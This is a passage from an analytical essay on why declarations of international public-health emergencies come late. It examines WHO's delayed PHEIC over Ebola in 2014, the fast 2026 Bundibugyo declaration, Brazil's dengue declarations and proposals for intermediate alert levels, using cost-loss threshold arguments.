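The fall in reported cases was misleading because many families distrusted the foreign medical teams and hid their sick relatives. Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, reports that Armand Sprecher, an MSF doctor, saw a clue in the few patients who still came to the clinic at Guéckédou, who were too ill to hide their sickness any longer. When an outbreak is really ending, Sprecher said, clinics admit plenty of people but few of them have Ebola. In Sierra Leone, investigators kept reporting that suspected cases were negative, but later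 genetic analysis traced at least 14 infections there to the funeral of a traditional healer who had died on 30 April, almost four weeks before the country confirmed its first case. A statistical detector that relied on case counts would have shown the outbreak subsiding while the virus was still spreading.

In early June the outbreak became the largest ever recorded, passing the 425 cases of Uganda's outbreak in 2000. On 20 June MSF's director of operations, Bart Janssens, called it "totally out of control", as Dilorenzo (2014) reported in *Doctors Without Borders*. Patients had appeared in more than 60 places, and MSF had no more teams to send. Officials in Guinea and Sierra Leone, including some from WHO, replied that the epidemic was under control and that MSF was causing needless panic. At a WHO meeting in Geneva at the end of June, MSF's Marie-Christine Ferir pleaded for help for Liberia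 while there was still time to stop the disease there. By her account, the others at the meeting listened but did not act.

On 20 July Patrick Sawyer, a Liberian-American lawyer, collapsed at the airport in Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, and infected 19 people before he died. On 24 July WHO raised the outbreak to its highest internal grade. On 30 July MSF's president, Joanne Liu, urged WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, to declare an emergency. In early August two American missionaries who had caught Ebola in Liberia flew home for treatment, which drew enormous publicity.

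Chan's Emergency Committee first met on 6 August. Two days later, WHO (2014) announced that the committee had unanimously found that the outbreak was a PHEIC. Almost all of the 20 weeks had passed before anyone consulted the committee, which needed two afternoons to decide.

### What WHO officials wrote in June

On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring a PHEIC, and asked for her opinion. Briand replied that a declaration would not help to fight the epidemic at that stage, and that the recommendations that had to come with it might hurt the country without improving public health. She regarded the Regulations as a last resort and thought it might be more effective "to use other diplomatic means for now". CBS News dates her reply to 5 June, but Honigsbaum dates it to 4 June.

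On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others warned Chan in a memo that Ebola might soon reach Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, but advised treating the outbreak as a "sub-regional public health issue". They wrote that declaring an emergency, or even calling a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act" and might make the affected countries less willing to cooperate. Chan later said that the first sign of a possible global emergency had come in late July, with the sick traveller in Lagos, which is hard to reconcile with the warning she was sent in June.

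These officials thought the danger was real, but they also thought a declaration would do a lot of harm (a high C in the cost-loss rule) and prevent little (a low L). Under that rule, a high C and a low L justify a high threshold even when the danger is serious. The question is whether the officials had good grounds for believing either that C was high or that L was low.

The officials were right to expect costs. Briand told the Associated Press that for a developing country a declaration was "sort of a death warrant", and more than 40 countries later restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO advised. But delaying the declaration did not prevent restrictions, because some neighbouring countries had restricted travel before August. The epidemic also did far more economic damage than the officials had feared from a declaration. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health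 Emergencies* (Siedner, Gostin and colleagues, 2015) cites a World Bank forecast that the three worst-affected countries would lose US$1.6 billion of economic growth in 2015, about 12% of their output. Suppose that in June the chance of such an epidemic was 10% and that a declaration would have prevented half of the loss. Declaring would then have been worthwhile even if it had cost up to $80 million in lost trade, not counting any lives saved.

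Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, said that calling the outbreak a global emergency would have been no magic bullet. WHO also complained that people confused a PHEIC with WHO's practical work, which had started in March. By mid-April it was coordinating about 65 foreign experts in Guinea, compared with the two to five it had usually sent in earlier outbreaks. Help did come slowly even after the declaration. *Ebola*, a report by a British parliamentary committee, found that other countries did not fully mobilise until September. But if a declaration takes weeks to bring help, that is another reason to make it early.

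The worry about a "hostile act" is the hardest to defend. WHO did not need Guinea's permission to call the Committee or to declare. Because WHO officials treated a meeting as nearly as provocative as a declaration, they went without the independent advice the Committee exists to give. Guinea's government was touchy, though. In May its president had reportedly accused MSF of spreading panic to raise money, and in June his officials were angry that WHO had published figures that differed from theirs.

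The leaked documents give a partial picture. The Associated Press published six of the documents it had received, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. Officials may also have had reasons for waiting that they preferred not to write down.

### The Panel's list of causes

In 2015 WHO appointed a group of outside experts under Barbara Stocking to assess its response. The report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, published that July, called the delays in declaring a PHEIC "significant and unjustifiable". It said that such decisions required independence and courage from the Director-General and her staff, and that in the early months these had been absent. It gave many causes for the delay:

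- **The affected countries** had weak health systems and poor surveillance. People hid cases and continued unsafe burials.
- **Some national authorities** at first denied the outbreak or its extent, partly because they feared the economic consequences of openness.
- **WHO's leaders** were reluctant to challenge governments and worried about trade. They lacked good data, because the organisations involved defined cases differently and would not share their figures. They had also faced criticism for declaring a PHEIC over H1N1 influenza.
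- **WHO's culture** was that of a technical adviser, unused to running large emergencies or confronting its member states.
- **Other countries** ignored warnings, partly because earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small. There was also no level of alert between an ordinary outbreak and a PHEIC.

The Panel did not say which of these mattered most, and some explain one period better than another. Poor data is a good explanation for April and May, when hidden cases made the epidemic appear to be dying out. It is less convincing for June, because better figures would have made the outbreak look worse, but the available ones already showed that it was serious. Formenty complained that Guinea was announcing only confirmed cases to reassure foreigners in the mining industry, though Guinea denied hiding anything. Sierra Leone told WHO to report only laboratory-confirmed deaths. Even so, WHO's bulletin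 of 4 June included 135 probable and suspected Guinean cases, and the published total was already close to the record for an Ebola outbreak.

The Panel also said that warnings from field staff either never reached WHO's leaders or failed to impress them. The first explanation no longer applied by 10 June, because the memo was addressed to Chan herself.

WHO was also short of people and money. Its outbreak department had shrunk by about 20% in 2013, and in the spring of 2014 it was also dealing with polio and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). On 2 June one of its scientists, Stephane Hugonnet, told a meeting that WHO was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". These shortages help to explain why WHO did too little in West Africa, but not why it failed to declare an emergency, since an organisation that cannot cope alone has a particularly good reason to call for help.

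Going further than the Panel, the lawyers Eccleston-Turner and McArdle argue in *The Law of Responsibility and the World Health Organisation* that WHO has a legal duty to declare a PHEIC in good time and that it breached this duty in 2014. The outbreak arguably met the legal definition by 31 March, when Liberia confirmed its first cases, but the Regulations give the Director-General a lot of discretion. The Panel called for timelines for rapid decisions, which suggests that WHO had no clear deadline in 2014.

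### Did the criticism of 2009 cause the delay?

There is some reason to think so. Chan made both declarations, and Fukuda, who had defended WHO's handling of the influenza pandemic, helped to send the June memo. Both had faced a year of accusations that they had alarmed the world needlessly. The Panel interviewed senior WHO staff, who may have said that these accusations affected their judgement, although the Panel's report does not say so. The report's wording is also imprecise, because the main complaints had been about the pandemic announcement, not the PHEIC.

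The internal arguments that the Associated Press quoted are about angering governments, damaging economies and disrupting the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, not about 2009. This does not rule out the theory that officials were afraid of being blamed again, because few would write that in an email. But the theory has much less direct evidence than the diplomatic and economic explanations do.

WHO also declared a PHEIC over polio in May 2014, a month before Briand advised against one for Ebola. This is good evidence that the influenza affair had not made Chan reluctant to declare emergencies in general. WHO might still have been afraid to declare one over a disease whose future course was much less certain. Polio was an easier case because it was a familiar disease with a cheap vaccine, and WHO and its partners had been trying to eradicate it since 1988. The Emergency Committee's main reason for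 the declaration was that further spread could ruin that effort, and few people were likely to call this scaremongering.

Honigsbaum, a historian, instead attributes the delay to a change in how specialists saw Ebola. In the 1990s, experts and journalists had presented it as a terrifying virus that might escape from Africa or become a weapon. By 2014, he argues, specialists saw it as a neglected tropical disease that caused occasional, short outbreaks in remote forests. In about two dozen outbreaks it had infected some 2,200 people and killed 1,500. Anyone going by that record alone would have put the chance of a catastrophe at a few per cent at most.

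People outside WHO also underestimated the outbreak. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came home from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked. The same month, David Heymann, who had left WHO for the think tank Chatham House, said that Ebola was too virulent to keep spreading if hospitals took proper precautions. Even MSF was inconsistent. Oliver Johnson, a British doctor in Sierra Leone's capital, remembered officials from both WHO and MSF telling him in March that there was nothing to fear, because Ebola had never caused a major urban outbreak. None of these outsiders had to answer for what WHO did in 2009, so their complacency suggests that WHO would probably have been slow in April and May even without the influenza affair.

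Honigsbaum's explanation works less well for June and July. By then Ebola was no longer following its earlier pattern, and WHO staff in Africa had noticed. He also overstates the role of the decision instrument annexed to the Regulations. Under it, governments must notify WHO of every case of polio or a new influenza virus, but they assess an Ebola outbreak before deciding whether to notify. (Honigsbaum writes at one point that polio makes a PHEIC automatic, but only the notification is automatic.) Guinea had notified WHO by 23 March, so this extra step cannot explain the delay in the months that followed.

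In his view, the 2009 criticism did matter, but through its effect on WHO's procedures. After the influenza affair, WHO introduced internal grades for emergencies, partly to make its decisions more transparent. Grade 2 allowed it to send experts to Guinea in 2014 without alarming the country's trading partners, which may have made a PHEIC seem less necessary. Yet the same framework included a "no regrets" policy. As Siedner and colleagues point out, staff were supposed to risk sending too much help rather than too little. It is odd that WHO adopted this policy if the criticism had simply made it afraid of overreacting.

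WHO gave the outbreak its top internal grade on 24 July, so it had accepted by then that this was a major emergency. It still waited another two weeks to declare a PHEIC, probably because it was concerned about how other countries would react.

The 2009 pandemic may have contributed more through the failure to follow the advice that came out of it. Harvey Fineberg's review committee had recommended a $100 million emergency fund and a reserve of health workers, but neither existed when Ebola broke out. The Panel thought the world would have been far better prepared if governments and WHO had carried out the committee's recommendations.

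### How blame moves a threshold

Fear of blame may explain little of the delay in 2014, but it could plausibly delay declarations in general. In the earlier threshold formula, the penalties for false and missed alarms stood for lost credibility, but a certifier may also count the blame its staff will suffer. With the same invented figures, a certifier that expects no blame has a threshold of 5%. If critics attack it for a false alarm and it then expects a penalty of 5 for another false alarm, its threshold rises to 24%.

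The agency then misses a real emergency, and new critics attack it for that. If the expected penalty for a missed alarm rises to 20, and the expected penalty for a false alarm falls to 1 as memory of the last one fades, the threshold for declaring an emergency drops back to about 5%. The threshold has moved a long way and back, although neither the cost of a response nor the harm it prevents has changed.

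Inquiries encourage such swings because each one usually examines a single error. Paul Flynn asked in 2010 why WHO had exaggerated a danger, and Stocking's Panel asked in 2015 why it had underestimated one. A body that declares emergencies will keep overcorrecting if it tries to satisfy whichever inquiry came last. It would do better to look for a threshold that both sets of critics could accept before knowing how the next emergency turns out.

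Changing the threshold changes the decision only if the certifier's estimate lies between the old threshold and the new one. If WHO's leaders thought in April that there was a 3% chance of disaster, they would have stayed silent with a threshold of either 5% or 24%. Their mistake would then have been the estimate, and telling them to be bolder would not have corrected it. In June, they expected further spread and still advised against declaring, so the threshold is more likely than the estimate to have been the problem.

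Blame can also be useful when a certifier's threshold is too high, because criticism for a missed alarm pushes the threshold down. Siedner and colleagues take roughly this view of Ebola. They accept that a premature PHEIC could waste scarce money and weaken the Regulations, but argue that for very dangerous diseases WHO should declare early and expect some declarations to prove unneeded.

WHO's later record only partly fits the theory. In 2016 it declared a PHEIC over Zika, a virus linked to birth defects, but not over yellow fever. Critics also accused it of delay over COVID-19 in 2020, when, under the theory, its experience with Ebola should still have made it quick to act. In May 2026 it declared a PHEIC over Ebola without waiting for a committee, as the theory would predict, but by then WHO had a different leader and a much clearer idea of what Ebola could do.

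### What an earlier declaration might have saved

Siedner and colleagues think that an earlier and more effective response would probably have saved many lives, but they do not model how many. The United States took six weeks after the declaration to commit $750 million and 3,000 troops. Siedner and colleagues write that in that time cases rose from about 1,100 to more than 6,500, and deaths from under 1,000 to about 3,000. Their starting figure for cases is too low, because WHO had already counted 1,711 by 4 August. Cases therefore nearly quadrupled rather than growing sixfold.

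If Chan had declared a PHEIC on 5 June and the American commitment had again followed six weeks later, it would have come in mid-July. WHO had counted 844 cases by 6 July, and the total was doubling about once a month. By a rough calculation, the Americans would have faced about 1,100 reported cases instead of 6,500.

That assumes governments would have reacted just as quickly to a smaller outbreak that had not yet left the region, and they might well not have. MSF's appeals in June had little effect, and Liu believed that the world began to wake up only when Ebola became a threat to other continents. MSF lists infections diagnosed in Texas and Spain among the events that changed people's minds. These came after the declaration, so they cannot have prompted it, but they may have prompted some of the help that followed. If WHO had declared a PHEIC in June, it would have had to persuade governments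 without those infections or a threat to other continents.

It is also unclear how much the foreign help achieved. Aid agencies needed two or three months to train their staff. In December, when cases were falling, they were still trying to deliver what governments had promised in September. MSF could not attribute the fall to any single cause. In August, before most of the foreign teams arrived, people in Liberia had begun to avoid touching one another and to travel less.

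A fast response contained Ebola in Nigeria, which had good laboratories and a stronger health system than Liberia's. After Sawyer's arrival, the government traced his contacts and kept the outbreak to 20 cases and eight deaths. In August 2014, a separate outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had dealt with Ebola several times before and ended this one after 66 cases.

Nobody can work out from the dates alone how many lives a declaration in June would have saved, but even short delays mattered because the epidemic was growing quickly. Between early August and mid-September, the number of cases doubled roughly every three and a half weeks. At that rate, if help had arrived two weeks sooner, there would have been about a third fewer cases to deal with.

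## Where the time goes before and after a declaration

A two-week delay does the same damage whether it happens during laboratory testing or committee deliberation. Mobilisation is the fourth stage, after detection, confirmation and decision, and lasts until money, staff and supplies reach the people who need them. The body that declares the emergency controls only the decision, though a declaration should also shorten mobilisation.

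Measurements of these stages depend on which dates a researcher picks. For each outbreak in WHO's public notices, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues estimated the days from the first symptoms to discovery and to the first public announcement. The two figures can differ a lot if a government discovers an outbreak and doesn't announce it.

### Politics and surveillance

In 2018 Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg of York University in Canada compared the delays before the world responded to H1N1 influenza, Ebola in West Africa and Zika. Slow political mobilisation caused almost twice as much delay as poor surveillance, according to YFile, the university's news site. They seem to count the decision to declare as part of mobilisation. If so, the dates for West Africa fit well, since detection and confirmation took about 14 weeks, and the declaration and the main American commitment took another 26.

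Disease severity did not explain how fast the world reacted. H1N1 was the mildest of the three diseases and got the quickest response, while Zika had reached 21 countries before WHO declared an emergency. Hoffman and Silverberg noticed that all three declarations came within days of the first infections of US citizens, and suggested that such infections might be necessary for a global response.

Three cases are very little evidence for such a conclusion. In 2009 the Californian patients also supplied some of the laboratory evidence that a new virus was spreading, so their infections may have mattered as much for scientific reasons as for political ones. The Ebola declaration of May 2026 looks like a counterexample, because WHO's statement that day mentions no American patient and the Director-General first reported one three days later.

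### Governments that would rather not report

A government may also delay reporting an outbreak because it doesn't want to disclose what it has found. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found that both unwillingness and inability to report caused delays. Better laboratories would therefore remove only part of the delay.

Governments have good reason to fear the consequences of reporting an outbreak. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) reports that close to a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and again during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Worsnop argues that a PHEIC can itself provoke such barriers unless states face greater consequences for ignoring WHO's advice. Some governments imposed restrictions before WHO declared either emergency, so declarations cannot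 be the only cause.

If Worsnop is right, a declaration that leads to trade bans delays detection of the next outbreak, even if the declaration was fully justified, because the bans give the next government a reason to keep quiet. This harm is separate from the cry-wolf effect. A higher threshold for declarations would reduce it, but so would anything that discouraged the bans.

Reporting an outbreak may also attract medical help, including vaccine, according to *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, a study of meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. A certifier whose declarations reliably bring help should therefore hear about outbreaks sooner.

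### Three weeks in 2026

Unwillingness to announce outbreaks seems to have played little part in the Ebola epidemic of 2026, at least at national level. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda both announced outbreaks on the day their laboratories confirmed the virus, and WHO thanked them for their frankness. The table gives the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **24 April** | A health worker falls ill and later dies in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province (the first known suspected case) |
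| **30 April** | The first samples test negative for Ebola |
| **5 May** | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri |
| **13 May** | A response team investigates |
| **15 May** | Laboratories confirm Bundibugyo virus, and both countries announce outbreaks |
| **17 May** | WHO declares a PHEIC |
| **19 May** | The Emergency Committee meets and agrees |
| **22 May** | WHO issues formal recommendations |

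Detection took 11 days, from the first known case to WHO's alert. Confirmation took another 10 days, and the decision took two. In its first notice about the outbreak, WHO (2026) blamed a "four-week detection gap", but the dates it gives for that gap are less than three weeks apart.

Detection may have taken longer than four weeks, because the health worker was probably not the first patient. Think Global Health (2026), an online magazine, reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the first case at around 1 April, which would mean detection took about five weeks. The Red Cross said that three of its workers who later died had probably caught the virus in late March.

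The size of the outbreak also suggests that it started earlier. The Congo had 246 suspected cases when the outbreak was confirmed, five times as many as Guinea had when it announced its outbreak in March 2014. The West African epidemic took about six months to grow that large. If the Bundibugyo virus spread at the same pace, it had been circulating for many months before then, but it may have spread faster.

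### A test that could not find the virus

Much of the delay came from relying on the wrong test. GeneXpert, the machine that local laboratories in the Congo use to test for Ebola, detects only the species that caused most earlier outbreaks. MSF Access's *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) calls this a critical weakness in Ebola surveillance. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the Congo's national biomedical research institute, told Michigan Public (2026) that the 30 April samples tested negative, as did others about two weeks later. Officials then sent samples hundreds of miles to his institute in Kinshasa, which found the virus.

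A test able to detect Bundibugyo could have confirmed the outbreak up to 15 days earlier. If cases were doubling every two weeks, the outbreak would have been about half the size when it was confirmed.

The negative results were evidence against Ebola, since they made the most common species unlikely. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors put the chance of Ebola at 50% before testing, and that one Ebola outbreak in ten involves a species the machine cannot detect. A negative result should then lower the chance to about 9%. That would still be ample reason to send samples to a better laboratory at once, because doing so costs far less than declaring an emergency.

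Unexplained negative results are common in the region, though. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, list four other clusters of illness resembling Ebola in March and April:

- a suspected case in the Congolese province of North Kivu
- a death in the province of Kasaï, where several other people had similar symptoms
- 35 illnesses in Burundi, five of them fatal
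- three suspected cases in South Sudan

Nobody has published a cause for any of these clusters. Investigators in Burundi ruled out Ebola and then tested for more than 200 other pathogens without success. Bhadelia and her co-authors do not claim that the clusters belonged to the Bundibugyo epidemic, and Kasaï is far from the others. In their view, the Ituri cluster was unusual only because the number of cases kept growing.

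If the four clusters were unrelated, a certifier who declared an emergency over all four and then over Ituri would have had a false-alarm ratio of 80%. But a certifier who ignored all such clusters would miss a real emergency. Bhadelia and her co-authors point to gaps in follow-up when common tests come back negative. Better follow-up would speed up confirmation without lowering the threshold for declaring.

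According to Think Global Health, some critics also fault WHO for being slow to share the notification. WHO heard about the illness on 5 May but waited for laboratory confirmation before announcing it on 15 May. The alert was worrying because it reported that four health workers had died within four days, but the first tests had pointed away from Ebola. The eight days between the alert and the field investigation are harder to justify, because sending investigators requires no declaration. Fighting in Ituri caused some of that delay by restricting the movement of response teams and samples.

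### Declaring before the Committee met

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, saved about two days by not waiting for the Committee, which then agreed with him. With cases doubling every two weeks, an outbreak grows by about 10% in two days but nearly triples in the three weeks between the first known case and confirmation. Skipping the Committee therefore helped much less than a better test would have. Acting without a committee would have mattered far more in 2014, when WHO officials put off calling one for months.

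The shortcut could have damaged WHO's credibility if the Committee had disagreed. That risk was small because a severe disease was already in two countries, but it would be larger in a borderline case.

The speed of the declaration led to one mistake, the inclusion of a Kinshasa case that WHO withdrew the same day after a negative test. The declaration was still justified by the two confirmed patients in Uganda. A certifier that acts on first results should check that its decision doesn't depend on any single one of them.

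WHO also handled the correction well. An editor's note showed both the old and the new wording, whereas in 2009 WHO had changed its description of a pandemic without telling readers. Correcting an error openly within a day probably damages credibility very little.

### What the quick declaration obtained

The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Gates Foundation soon pledged support, and WHO increased the total released from its own contingency fund to US$3.9 million. In 2014, the main American commitment came six weeks after the declaration.

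On 28 May the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention alleged that pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in a week. *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026) reports that the agency and WHO were seeking $518 million for a continental response plan. The reduced pledges would have covered little more than half of that.

Uganda controlled its outbreak more successfully than the Congo. It postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract two million people, and declared its outbreak over on 28 July after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. WHO's emergency declaration may have helped, since WHO had advised affected countries to consider postponing mass gatherings. But Uganda had confirmed its first case two days before the declaration and had its own reasons to act. Kenya and Nigeria later reported cases too, and by mid-November both had begun the 42-day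 countdown to declaring their outbreaks over.

A declaration could not produce a vaccine, a treatment or a convenient test. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) warned laboratories that the GeneXpert testing machine could not detect the Bundibugyo virus, and urged researchers to check the accuracy of another machine already used in the field. IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45*, an update on the development of tests, treatments and vaccines, reported that there was still no approved bedside test for the virus at day 45. Langtree's summary, last updated in late August, says authorities were preparing trials of two treatments and of a drug for people exposed to the virus.

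### Why the epidemic grew anyway

The following counts come from WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) for May, from Bhadelia and colleagues for June, from Langtree for July, and from WHO's notices for August, November and December.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the Congo | Confirmed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **24 May** | 105 | 10 |
| **17 June** | 896 | 234 |
| **30 July** | 3,605 | 1,587 |
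| **26 August** | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| **17 November** | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| **2 December** | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The steep rise in May and June partly reflects laboratories catching up with samples from people who were already ill. Since then the epidemic has stopped accelerating. The Congo confirmed about 81 cases a day between 30 July and 26 August, 70 a day from then until 17 November, and 62 a day over the next two weeks. That is a slow improvement at best, and WHO still describes transmission as high and sustained.

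A fast declaration was not enough to contain the outbreak in the Congo. The declaration came two days after confirmation, compared with 20 weeks for the West African epidemic. Yet about six months after each outbreak was announced, the Congo had nearly twice as many cases as West Africa, which had some 6,500.

It doesn't show that the declaration was useless, however, because the 2026 outbreak started from a much larger base. West Africa's count grew from 49 to about 6,500 in six months (more than 130-fold), while the Congo's grew from 246 to 11,613 (about 47-fold). This comparison is rough, because the Congo's first figure counts suspected cases and its later one only confirmed cases, and both epidemics were larger at the start than anyone knew.

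Conditions in eastern Congo also made the epidemic unusually hard to control. Fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people in Ituri in the two months before the declaration, and miners constantly moved in and out of the area. When the outbreak was confirmed, health workers had listed only 65 contacts of patients, about one for every four suspected cases. Several of those contacts fell ill and died before anyone could isolate them.

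Detection also remains slow for individual patients, and an early declaration can do little for those who are found only after they die. Of the 720 deaths that the Congo reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 occurred outside treatment centres. In the eight weeks to early December, health workers followed up 79% to 84% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%.

Cuts in aid may have added to the delay. Many critics say surveillance was weakened by the closure of the US Agency for International Development, staff cuts at the CDC and the disruption of other American aid. According to Think Global Health, gaps in capacity and funding probably hampered the agencies involved, but nobody has measured how many days the cuts added. The lack of a suitable test would have delayed confirmation even with more staff.

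### A year and four meetings

The slowest Ebola declaration came during an earlier epidemic in the same part of the Congo. The government announced that outbreak on 1 August 2018, and WHO declared a PHEIC on 17 July 2019. The Emergency Committee had met in October, April and June and advised against a declaration each time. It recommended one at its fourth meeting, a few days after a patient reached Goma, a large city on the border with Rwanda.

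By the June meeting the virus had crossed into Uganda, and the epidemic seemed to meet the legal definition of a PHEIC. But Committee members doubted that a declaration would bring much help and feared that it would lead to border closures. Like WHO's officials in 2014, they considered the effects of a declaration as well as whether the emergency was real.

| Epidemic | From announcement to PHEIC | Cases when WHO declared | Vaccine in use | Total cases |
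|---|---|---|---|---|
| **West Africa, 2014–16** | 20 weeks | More than 1,700 | Not until trials in 2015 | More than 28,600 |
| **Congo, 2018–20** | 50 weeks | About 2,500 | Yes | 3,317 confirmed |
| **Congo, 2026** | 2 days | About 250, nearly all suspected | No | 12,550 confirmed by 2 December |

The smallest epidemic had the longest wait for a declaration. The vaccine is probably a large part of why the epidemic was smaller, since health workers began using it within days of the announcement and eventually vaccinated more than 300,000 people. WHO and its partners had also mobilised long before the declaration, which shows that the stages need not happen in order.

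The year's wait may still have done harm, since more than two-thirds of the cases occurred before WHO declared an emergency, and earlier funding might have prevented some of them. But the three epidemics differ in so many ways that the speed of the declaration cannot explain their sizes.

### Brazil's missing declarations

A certifier can also be slow when data are plentiful and there is no risk of offending foreign governments. In 2024, Brazil had its largest recorded epidemic of dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, with about 3,300 cases per 100,000 people. State and city governments could declare a public health emergency to gain more flexible funding. In *Early Warning Systems and Emergency Declarations During Brazil's Largest Dengue Outbreak*, Barberia, Boing and colleagues (2026) checked whether these governments did so in time.

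They compared each week's cases and deaths with records from the previous ten years and sorted the weeks into four levels: normal, mobilisation, alert and epidemic. A place reached the epidemic level if cases were already unusually high and growing exponentially, or if the death rate had risen for five weeks in a row. A declaration counted as timely if it came in the first week at that level.

| | States | State capitals |
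|---|---|---|
| **Declared in time or early** | 0 | 0 |
| **Declared late** | 11 | 12 |
| **Reached the epidemic level but never declared** | 13 | 12 |
| **Never reached the epidemic level** | 3 | 3 |

States that declared an emergency, counting the Federal District as a state, did so three to 19 weeks after first reaching the alert level or higher. Five of the 12 capitals with late declarations relied on their state's declaration.

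The number of consecutive weeks a state spent at the epidemic level was the only factor that clearly predicted a declaration. Each extra week was associated with 35% higher odds that the state would declare. But the count can include weeks after the declaration, which cannot have caused it, so it may partly reflect the overall severity of the epidemic.

Barberia and colleagues suggest that some officials expected existing resources to be enough or counted on help from a higher level of government. Others may have feared that a declaration would look like an admission of failure, especially with city elections due that October. The statistics show no clear effect of politics, but with only 27 states, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

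Calling the declarations "late" is somewhat harsh. The study applied risk levels from a national plan that the health ministry published in 2025, so officials in 2024 did not have those exact triggers. They also had to show that the outbreak could overwhelm local services, which a state with spare hospital beds might not have been able to do.

The alert level was also too sensitive to help officials decide when to declare an emergency. Six states, including São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, stayed at alert or above for all 48 weeks of the study. They had already reached that level by the end of October 2023, months before the epidemic peaked, which accounts for the longest lags.

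Even by the stricter epidemic level, no state declared an emergency in time. In 2024 a state could spend weeks at that level without its governor declaring one, and 13 states never did. Barberia and colleagues call for institutions that connect early warnings to prompt decisions.

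## Alternatives to a single yes-or-no declaration

A certifier who can only declare or stay silent has to treat very different situations alike. With a threshold of 20%, the certifier must treat an outbreak with a 19% chance of becoming a disaster like a rumour, and one with a 21% chance like a catastrophe already under way. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Graded alerts, published probabilities, provisional declarations and automatic numerical triggers are all attempts to improve on this.

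### The committee that split over COVID-19

WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 January 2020 to discuss whether the outbreak of a new coronavirus in Wuhan, China, was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The members disagreed, and the Director-General asked them to meet again the next day. WHO (2020) reported that China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths by then. The virus was passing from person to person, travellers had carried it to other countries, and about a quarter of the confirmed cases were severe. The members still disagreed, and several thought it too early to declare a PHEIC, "given its restrictive and binary nature".

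That objection is about what a declaration does rather than how dangerous the virus was. The Committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, which suggests that some members wanted to raise an alarm but thought the only one available was too strong. The Committee also advised China to screen departing travellers and told other countries to prepare for cases, but this advice lacked the formal status of recommendations made under a PHEIC.

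The Committee met again on 30 January and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC. According to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020), China now had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and another 18 countries had 83 cases. Confirmed cases in China had risen 14-fold in a week, though part of the rise probably came from laboratories catching up on testing.

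Jee (2020), one of the committee's 15 members, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that the first meeting, on 22 and 23 January, produced no declaration because a declaration requires consensus. The Regulations contain no such rule, and the Director-General could have declared an emergency on his own, as he later did over mpox. But if a committee does wait for consensus, the evidence has to satisfy its most hesitant member, whereas under a majority vote it would only have to satisfy the member in the middle.

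It is unclear how much the lost week mattered. Many governments did little in February even after the declaration, so they might not have done more with an extra week.

### When a middle level helps

A middle level of alert is useful if it gets people to take cheap precautions that prevent much of the harm. Suppose a full response costs 4 and prevents a loss of 20, so the certifier should declare an emergency when the chance of that loss is above 20%. An alert, under which governments order tests and train staff, costs 0.5 and prevents half the loss. The table shows the average cost of each choice, with the lowest in bold.

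| Chance of an emergency | Silence | Alert | Full declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | **0.6** | 0.8 | 4 |
| 10% | 2 | **1.5** | 4 |
| 30% | 6 | **3.5** | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.5 | **4** |

The alert is the best choice between 5% and 35%. Without it, the best choice would be silence up to 20% and a full declaration above that. Adding a middle level therefore raises the threshold for a full declaration, in this example from 20% to 35%. If governments then ignore the alert, the certifier will have delayed the declaration without any benefit.

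If the alert still costs 0.5 but instead prevents a loss of only 1, it is never the best choice, because at any probability either silence or a full declaration has a lower expected cost.

American tornado alerts have two levels that call for different behaviour. A tornado watch means conditions over a large area could produce tornadoes in the next few hours, and residents need only keep listening and decide where they would shelter. A warning means somebody has seen a tornado or radar suggests one, and people should take cover at once. Because responding to a watch takes little effort, forecasters can be wrong about watches much more often than about warnings. The main weakness is that the two words sound alike and some people confuse them.

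WHO's influenza phases in 2009 worked less well. Harvey Fineberg, who led the review of WHO's response, wrote in a medical journal that the scheme had "more phases than there were differentiating responses", according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*. WHO went from phase 3 to phase 5 within two days in late April 2009. A health ministry that already had a pandemic plan may have had little new to do at each step. The phases measured only spread, so adding more would not have shown governments how severe the disease was.

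### The intermediate level that WHO never adopted

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel suggested in 2015 that WHO add a level of alert below a PHEIC, and that an Emergency Committee start work at that stage. WHO passed the idea to a review committee, which proposed an "International Public Health Alert" in 2016. The review committee described the weeks before a declaration as a time of apparent standstill, when governments either did not know what to do or issued advice that might contradict WHO's.

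Under the proposal, a standing committee would advise the Director-General on alerts. WHO would also publish a manual explaining the criteria for an alert and the funding and action that would follow. The reviewers thought WHO could do this without amending the Regulations.

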